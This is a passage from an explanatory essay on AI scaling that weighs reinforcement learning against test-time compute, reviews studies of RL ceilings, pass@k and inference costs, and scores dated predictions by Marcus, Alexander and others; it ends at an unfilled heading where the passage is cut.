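*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, accepts that test-time compute often helps more than RL on tasks a model can already solve. But it points out that RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of test-time compute would have solved before. Ord's exchange rate can't capture this, because it treats RL and test-time compute as different ways to gain the same points on one test.

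The reply's main complaint is that Ord's evidence is thin. He read two slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and outsiders don't know the details that might have affected them. The missing numbers matter less than they seem to, because Ord needs only the ratio between the two ends of each axis, and OpenAI later published a version of the charts that shows it. The more serious problems are that there are few points and that nearly all of them come from one company and one mathematics competition.

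Epoch AI also expects better algorithms to make RL more efficient. OpenAI had little reason to economise when RL was a tiny part of its training costs, and it has probably improved its methods since. In one academic comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. If the RL slope in Ord's estimate doubled, RL would need two tenfold increases instead of four, and his factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

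The comparison shows that the figure of 10,000 is specific to the methods of 2024 and early 2025. It used far less compute than OpenAI's training runs, so it doesn't show that the slope for leading models has doubled. I still think Ord is right about the direction, since several comparisons agree on it and Epoch AI doesn't dispute that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs that users must pay for each time.

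### RL curves that level off

The academic comparison came from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems and tracked the share that the model solved as training went on. An S-shaped curve fit the results better than a power law:

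R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value for their best method in one comparison, the model has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Even a hundredfold increase in compute after that would add less than 1% of the total gain.

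This fits Ord's straight lines, which he takes to be the middle of an S-curve. Extending such a line can therefore make RL look better than it is, because the line keeps rising past the ceiling.

The ceiling can be raised, however. Khatri and colleagues' best method had a ceiling of 61%, and several well-known methods had lower ones. In one experiment, doing part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. A much larger model passed the smaller one's score with a sixth of the RL compute. So when an RL run levels off, it has reached the limit of one combination of model, method and training problems, and its developers may be able to go further by changing any of them.

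Khatri and colleagues also used their curves for prediction. They fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. This helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it covers only a doubling of compute, whereas the pre-training trends of Kaplan and colleagues held over factors of millions.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after RL on their first attempt and over 1,024 attempts. Most often, the trained model did better on its first attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts than the original model. To see how both can happen, suppose RL raises the chance of solving one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers the chance of solving another from 1% to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model will almost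 certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can only solve the first.

RL didn't always narrow the range of problems a model could solve. Training a Qwen model on maths with RL raised its score on BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved before, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also sorted the same model's answers to 240 questions by strategy. After RL, it used fewer strategies per question (2.66 instead of 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. The original model might have found some of those strategies with more attempts. RL therefore seems to make a model favour certain strategies, which raises or lowers its score depending on whether a new problem needs them.

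### When longer thinking stops helping

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled how long two open models with 32 billion parameters thought. If a model tried to finish early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to its chain, and when it reached the limit they made it answer. These are the scores of the stronger model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 60 AIME problems:

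| Length of chain (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Doubling the chain from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added almost 9 points, the next doubling added about 7, and the one after that only 1. Zhou and colleagues call the decline after 12,000 tokens "overthinking." They read 80 cases in which a right answer had become wrong and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it.

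The plateau is clearer than the decline, because the drops are small. The 0.9-point drop on 60 problems amounts to about half a problem. On 198 difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions.

Zhou and colleagues also report that, beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. I would not rely on those counts. In one run, the answer to a problem can change from wrong to right at most once more than it changes back, so across 60 problems the difference can't exceed 60. The paper reports 142 changes for the better and 31 for the worse from 1,000 tokens onwards, a difference of 111, although it describes the models' outputs as deterministic.

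The best length depended heavily on the problem's difficulty. On the easiest MATH problems the model did best with about 1,000 tokens, while on the hardest it kept improving up to about 7,500. A fixed limit therefore wastes computation on easy questions or stops the model too early on hard ones. When models choose the length themselves, their longest chains have the lowest accuracy, but this doesn't show that the extra length caused the mistakes, because models also write more on harder problems.

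Forcing a model to keep thinking is also an unnatural test, and a model that RL has taught when to stop might avoid the decline. Astra's score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, was highest at maximum effort. The study shows that the benefit of longer thinking has a limit for a given model and problem, but it doesn't show where that limit lies for the leading models of late 2026.

### Pre-training a model to answer many times

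If users will sample many answers, the best model to train is smaller than the one Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds the compute used for sampling to that formula. A model half the size needs half the compute per token, so it can write twice as many answers with the same test-time compute.

Their best models were much smaller than usual and had trained on far more text, which researchers call overtraining. In one comparison, two models with the same training and test-time budgets had to supply the last word of a passage. The model with 455 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, could generate about two answers within the test-time budget and succeeded 27.3% of the time. The model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, could generate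 27 answers and succeeded 49.9% of the time.

The smaller model also did better on the other seven tasks, but this comparison counts a success whenever any of a model's answers is right. It therefore assumes a perfect checker, which Brown and colleagues found that many tasks lack. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and none had RL training to reason at length. The recommendation best suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out a good answer. Developers already overtrain small models simply because they are cheaper to run. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or almost 900 per parameter.

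### Who predicted these curves?

Andy Jones described both kinds of scaling for a board game more than three years before o1. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play Hex. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Performance improved smoothly, and extra computation during play could replace computation during training at a predictable rate.

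The rate at which test-time compute could replace training compute surprised Jones, who had expected test-time compute to be much less effective. He suggested that it helps so much because a search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position. He also warned that the smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers soon found similar training curves for Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used Jones's data to show that test-time curves could be extrapolated.

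The early predictions for language models were less precise. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that developers would run models for longer and train them with RL, but he gave no curve. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how much test-time compute could replace training compute. Brown and colleagues published fitted curves for repeated sampling in July 2024, two months before OpenAI published its charts.

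Reasoning models therefore "scaled as predicted" in the sense that scores kept rising with the logarithm of test-time and RL compute, but no one knew the rate in advance. The RL slope for language models became public only when OpenAI published it, and Ord and Epoch AI still disagreed about it 17 months later. Models have improved a great deal since then, but without knowing how much RL compute they used, outsiders can't tell whether the slope has become steeper or developers have used more compute.

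## How much of the gain each kind of scaling explains

Outsiders without figures for RL compute can still count the tokens a model writes. If they also have its base model, they can estimate how much of an improvement came with longer answers. Ord did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He concluded that longer chains of thought accounted for most of its lead over its presumed base model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

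### Thirty times as many tokens

Ord used Epoch AI's test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several reasoning lengths:

1. He plotted the scores against the number of tokens written, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through the reasoning model's results.
2. He found the height of the line at the number of tokens the base model writes. The gap between the base model's score and the line is the gain from RL at equal length.
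3. He credited the rest of the gain, from that point on the line up to the longest answers, to longer reasoning.

He applied this to the hardest problems in MATH (level 5), the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of AIME-style practice problems.

| Test | RL at equal length | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
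| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's.

The choice of base model is a guess, but a wrong guess would probably strengthen Ord's conclusion. If the true base model was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RL added even less at equal length. The straight line is a bigger problem because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true curve must bend near both ends. Ord concedes that the straight line inflates the 92%, but he reports that RL still accounts for the smaller part whichever S-shaped curve he fits. All three results also come from one pair of models made by one company.

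A deeper difficulty is that the two gains depend on each other. RL taught the model to use a long chain, so the 28 points from longer reasoning might not exist without RL. Suppose the base model would gain only 5 points on MATH if made to write 30 times as much. Counting length first would then attribute 5 of the 34 points to longer reasoning and 29 to RL, and the share from longer reasoning would fall from 82% to 15%. Ord accepts that RL makes the longer reasoning productive. His percentages are therefore best read as showing how much of the gain users have to pay for again with every question.

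### Why Epoch AI got an even split

Two months before Ord, Anson Ho and Arden Berg studied the same two Claude models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They estimated how much pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to scores within a family of models, then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score. For both the Claude and OpenAI models, they estimated roughly ten times as much compute, although the Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times.

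Ho and Berg separated the effects of reasoning training and test-time compute using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. Without it, the model still improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they attributed that gain to reasoning training and the rest to test-time compute. The two contributions were roughly equal. If the total gain is a factor of ten, each contributes a factor of about 3.2, since the factors multiply.

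But Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Epoch AI mentions this as a source of uncertainty, while Ord's method corrects for it. The correction explains most of the disagreement. Ord's line for MATH rises 28 points over a 30-fold increase in length, or 19 points per tenfold increase, so writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. With the 6 points from RL at equal length, the model without extended thinking accounts for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%. That is not far from half, and the remaining difference could easily come from measuring in multiples of compute instead of percentage points.

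Ord's split separates training from test-time compute better because it compares answers of equal length. Neither split describes language models in general. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and little gain on a test of creative writing or a test of identifying where a photograph was taken.

### What the base model could already do

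If RL adds only a few points at equal length, it may be drawing out abilities the model acquired in pre-training. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL should raise pass@1, but if it also teaches a model to solve new problems, it should raise pass@k for large k.

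Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on maths, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts each. The pattern was the one Cheng and colleagues later found, with the base models usually overtaking the RL-trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through RL training and tested it on 821 maths problems it had not trained on:

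| RL steps | First attempt | At least one of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one its starting model had missed.

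A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, especially when it gets hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's chains for the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and judged that 5 of 6 had at least one correct chain. One chain they print as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, and the model correctly answers 73. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gives 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the answer is right partly by luck, because the two errors cancel when the model subtracts one total from the other.

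The programming results show the same pattern, and they are more reliable because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. Yue and colleagues' main finding therefore looks solid for the models they tested, though they leave open whether much more RL would take a model past its base model.

They found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, does let the model solve problems it couldn't before. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. They think this is because a teacher can show a model reasoning it would never have written, while RL can reinforce only what the model writes itself.

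### Training past the useful point

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. During RL, a model typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of them succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably near 1 in 8, and the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can hardly improve its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which hurts its performance on other problems.

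In their own runs, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the problems raised the first-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' table fits this account, since most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps and most of the decline came later.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although a larger number changed from solvable to unsolved. Some of the apparent gains may be noise. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so a later success doesn't prove that it learned anything. Better evidence comes from their experiment of training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

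### Problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything their models learned, which nobody can do with a commercial model. They trained small, 100-million-parameter models on invented arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL and tested the models on longer problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

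RL did not raise pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, regardless of which problems it used for training. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, but only when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. RL also enabled the models to apply their skills in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if at least 1% of the pre-training data had involved that setting, but not if only 0.1% had.

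Several later experiments had similar results. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model that had seen two-part problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found something similar with three small models. Knowing every component was not enough if the model never produced a complete solution during training, because there was then nothing to reward. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but left it near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

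RL can look like both amplification and new ability, partly because the success rates of a problem's steps multiply. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model can already do each one but gets it right only half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so few training runs would see a success. If RL on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this is how RL-trained models come to solve problems that were out of reach before.

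The effect of RL also depends on the training that comes before it. Developers usually train a pre-trained model on written solutions before they start RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after this stage raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pre-trained model raised both. Yue and colleagues had suggested that models might learn more from RL if they could act repeatedly and see the results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this suggestion. It found that agents trained this way stayed ahead of their base models however many attempts both were allowed.

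Some researchers still hold the narrower view. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RL on school maths problems. They found that its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes hardly changed and concluded that RL only makes the model produce its best reasoning first. But over the same training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. The experiment also covers only one small model, whose first-attempt accuracy rose by only three points.

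Pre-training seems to supply the components of a solution, and RL seems to make them reliable enough to combine. How far RL can take a model beyond its base model depends on whether the base model ever reaches a full solution by itself. These experiments used much smaller models and much less RL than the leading developers use. A developer could move well past the base model in small stages by adding slightly harder problems as its model improves, and none of these studies shows where that progress would stop.

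### Did pre-training stall?

Ord begins his decomposition by saying that the scaling-up of pre-training "stalled out". He is more careful in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report from the same month. There he cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and says that growth now seems slower but that nobody outside the companies knows by how much. He adds that the scaling laws may still hold, and that developers may be unable to exploit them as quickly because good training text is running out.

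GPT-4.5 is the usual example of pre-training stalling. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used more compute to train it than to train o1, yet o1 did better on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. That comparison shows that reasoning training was a better use of compute at the time, but not that more pre-training had stopped helping. Showing that would require comparing GPT-4.5 with a smaller model that also answered without a chain of thought.

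Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page summarises its later estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If so, OpenAI chose to reduce pre-training from one flagship to the next. While scaling RL still took little compute, any company with limited chips had reason to use them for RL first. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but checking the forecast would require a breakdown of its training compute, which leading developers tend to keep private.

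The pace of improvement doesn't show how much each kind of scaling contributed either. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that this change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but it came five months before OpenAI previewed o1, so something else may have contributed. Pre-training probably did, since models have also become better at answering in a single pass and Epoch AI sees no sign that RL caused that improvement.

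### Better algorithms and better data

Developers also need less compute each year to train a model to a given standard. The claims "scaling works" and "scaling has hit a wall" both leave this out, and estimates of the yearly reduction differ enormously. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better algorithms had contributed a great deal to progress over the previous decade, but less than growth in compute.

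*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from AI, gives one of the highest estimates. The essay tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. On a weighted average, that amount fell by a factor of about 60 a year, halving every two months. One commenter agreed that the rate was well above threefold a year but thought 60 too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and partly because later models have more reasoning training. The second objection matters a great deal here because some of a reasoning model's score comes from test-time compute, which this method doesn't count. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms is therefore more compute used per answer.

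Over two years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 9-fold and a 60-fold annual gain to 3,600-fold. That range is too wide to show whether algorithms or compute contributed more to recent models.

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that few algorithmic changes in the past three years had a massive impact. The main ones were mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL that uses more carefully selected text, and RL with automatic checks. Both depend heavily on data quality. Minerva's 2022 results on MATH were earlier evidence for this view.

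*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts data separately, including material that companies buy from human experts and text written by stronger models. It also treats RL separately, as a change that nobody can convert into a compute saving. It concludes that claims of steady exponential gains in training efficiency are wrong. A later comment in the same debate, *Fwiw it's unclear to me whether epoch's methodology would make this mistake*, says everyone accepts that newer models get more from the same compute, and that data and algorithms both contribute. The dispute is over the size of these effects. Some improvements save more compute in larger models, so the gain from a better algorithm depends partly on how much compute the developer has.

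If data accounts for a large share of the gain, optimists can't credit compute alone, and they have to explain where the next supply of expert material will come from. It would also give some support to critics such as Chollet, who said that models improve in weak areas because people patch the failures, although the patches seem to have improved models far more than he expected.

### The price of a longer answer

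Ord thinks the new kind of scaling is much less attractive because test-time compute has to be paid for with every answer. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day of its release. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do.

Epoch AI replies that the price of any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. It used about a ninth as many tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

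At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer, like the one Ord found on MATH, disappears in about two years. If costs fall tenfold a year, it disappears in about 18 months. Epoch AI cautions that the decline may slow because models can't shrink forever. It also cautions that cheap models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Both sides can be right, because Epoch AI tracks the price of a capability that already exists, while Ord tracks the price of the best available. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found both patterns in one collection of benchmark prices. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but much of the progress in top scores came from models that were more expensive to run. Users can get today's best performance cheaply if they wait a year or two, but they may see no saving if they always want the best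 model.

Epoch AI also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that these costs should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. A model may use more compute because it does a larger task or because it needs more compute for the same amount of human work, and only the second could make it uneconomical. Suppose a person charges $60 for a one-hour job and a model does it for $2. If the model's successor does a ten-hour job for $20, the cost is ten times higher but still a thirtieth of the human price. If the successor needs $400 for that job, the cost is two-thirds of the human price, and another such increase would make the model more expensive than the person.

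Ord's decomposition belongs to the second case, since the questions in MATH stayed the same while the answers grew 30 times longer. Even so, 30 times a few cents can be much less than a mathematician's fee for the same problem. The growth in METR's time horizons is harder to classify. A 12-hour programming task takes a model more tokens than a 4-minute one, just as it takes a person more time, so a rising cost per task doesn't by itself show that models' progress depends on ever more computation. To find out, researchers would need to track the cost of successful runs as a fraction of human pay at each task length, from one generation of models to the next.

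## How the dated predictions turned out

Some forecasts in this debate included a task and a deadline, so we already know how they turned out. But it will take years to find out whether models stay cheaper than the people they might replace.

This section applies the same rule to both sides. A prediction is judged right or wrong if it named a task or quantity, gave a date, and has a recorded outcome. It is open if its date is still to come as of October 2026, and not testable if it gave no date or named no task or quantity. This rule leaves out some good forecasts, such as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast about running models for longer, which roughly came true but gave no checkable quantity. It also leaves out many of the critics' best-known claims, including some that now look wrong.

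### Mistakes that later models stopped making

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. It completed a prompt about someone who grew up in Hamburg by saying that they spoke fluent English. Marcus took the results as a clear sign that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". Later that year he and Davis published a similar list of GPT-3's failures, including the story of the fatal grape juice.

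The blogger Scott Alexander tried both lists on a later version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, he credits it with passing five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and 4.5 of the six that the earlier GPT-3 had failed. The later model had the thirsty person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the drink. The lawyer in another story still wore a bathing suit to court, but the model added that this was not normally appropriate. Alexander also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had corrected the model's answers to the published ones.

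The test was small, and Alexander was the only judge. He called the newer model bigger, but OpenAI had also fine-tuned its later versions of GPT-3, so the results don't show that size alone fixed the mistakes.

Marcus set no deadline for either list, so neither counts as a failed prediction. He had offered the mistakes as evidence of a deeper problem, and in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* he stands by his diagnosis that language models lack robust models of how events unfold. Alexander accepted that such a gap might exist, but argued that these examples were no evidence for it, since a newer model got most of them right within a year or two.

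### A bet about five pictures

Alexander's bet with a reader called Vitor did have a deadline. In June 2022, OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, an image model that often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. Vitor thought they reflected a fundamental limit of these systems. They agreed on five prompts, including one for an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win $100 if, by 1 June 2025, a model given ten tries at each prompt got every detail right at least once for three of the five.

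Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the number of prompts that the best available model got right:

- June 2022, DALL-E 2: none
- September 2022, Google's Imagen: one
- January 2024, DALL-E 3: two
- December 2024, Imagen 3: three, in Alexander's own judgement
- June 2025, GPT-4o: all five

Branwen, whom they had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. But Alexander had been much too optimistic about the speed of progress. In September 2022 he announced that he had already won, then withdrew the claim after graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI looked at the pictures. He had also guessed that a DALL-E 3, bigger but otherwise much the same, would arrive in a year or two and solve all of these problems, but DALL-E 3 solved only two of them.

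Metaculus forecasters made the same mistake. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% on a question that resolved "No". After that failure, Surge AI was still confident that a model would win by 2025, and one did.

A model that was usually wrong could have won the bet. If it drew each prompt correctly only one time in five, it would have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries, and a 99% chance of doing so for three or more of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first attempt.

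In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus wrote, "I agree that Alexander won his bet," but he denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts as described. The bet's prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for five new characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a five-legged dog, it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a long prompt about a fox that GPT-4o got wrong. But Marcus conceded that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. It also got at least one of his other new prompts right, which memorising pictures would not explain.

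He then made his own prediction that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and it remains open. Image models have kept improving since. Marcus's 2022 essay *Horse Rides Astronaut* was about their failures. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. One picture is little evidence of how often the model succeeds.

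### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus has published more dated predictions than most people in this debate. His seven predictions for 2024 included a price war, no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and no massive advance, by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with o3 as a possible exception.

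Marcus's prediction that 2024 would bring no massive advance was right in that OpenAI released no model called GPT-5, which many people had expected. But the prediction was arguably wrong about progress, because OpenAI did introduce o1, which solved far more AIME problems than GPT-4o.

In the same review he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. He also said that his forecast of a year of disillusionment was overstated and that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared.

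Marcus's list for 2025 sorted 25 predictions by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. That is a good score, but he marked it himself, and at least nine of the 17 were predictions that something already true in 2024 would continue, such as copyright lawsuits and the United States having little AI regulation. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can compare his score with what a cautious person would have got by predicting no change.

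Marcus predicted that AI agents would be endlessly hyped in 2025 but far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Early that year Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, expected agents to bring a "digital labor revolution". Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* reports that it did not happen. In one case ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Newport treats programming as the exception, since no other kind of work got an equivalent of coding agents such as Claude Code. Marcus deserves credit for predicting that agents would stay unreliable when others expected a great deal of change. He had named unreliability as the main obstacle for years, and it remained despite better benchmark scores.

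He was also right to doubt that larger pre-trained models would keep bringing leaps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment by that standard, and it did worse than o1 on at least one test. His formal prediction was weaker. He wrote with low confidence that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, as judged by community consensus. GPT-5 came out that August, and he called it underwhelming, but there is no agreed way to measure community consensus.

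His financial forecasts have done worse. He thought 2025 could well be the year AI companies' valuations began to fall. At the end of that year he was still waiting for the decline, and wrote that valuations might rise first.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most carefully defined forecast still open is a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. A panel of judges will decide, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it.

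Three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. An AI that did everything else would complete only seven, so Brundage needs it to do at least one of these three. He nevertheless gave Marcus odds of ten to one. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Early in the bet, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

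Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and by his own count none did. Models have improved a good deal since then. One of the tasks is to learn almost any new video game within hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to that task, though the games in the test are small and simple.

### Forecasts of faster progress

In April 2024 Elon Musk wrongly guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against him, and reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had made a similar offer over an earlier claim by Musk about AGI.

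One of Alexander's earlier predictions was also wrong. When they made their bet, Vitor reminded him that in 2020 he had expected models with about 100 trillion parameters by 2022. PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion, less than a hundredth as many.

Forecasts about pre-training alone are harder to score, because their makers seldom gave dates. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes how quickly the industry changed its mind. Until late 2024, most insiders expected larger models to keep bringing gains for the foreseeable future. Then news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known supporter of scaling, told Reuters that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again".

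Narayanan and colleagues called it premature to declare the end of model scaling, because nobody outside the companies knew why the larger models had not appeared. They also concluded that insiders' forecasts deserve no special trust. Sutskever, for example, had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money and to play it down once he ran a start-up with far less capital. The same suspicion applies to critics who sell an alternative. Marcus ended an April 2025 post, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, by saying he was looking for investors in other approaches.

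### A panel of 421 forecasters

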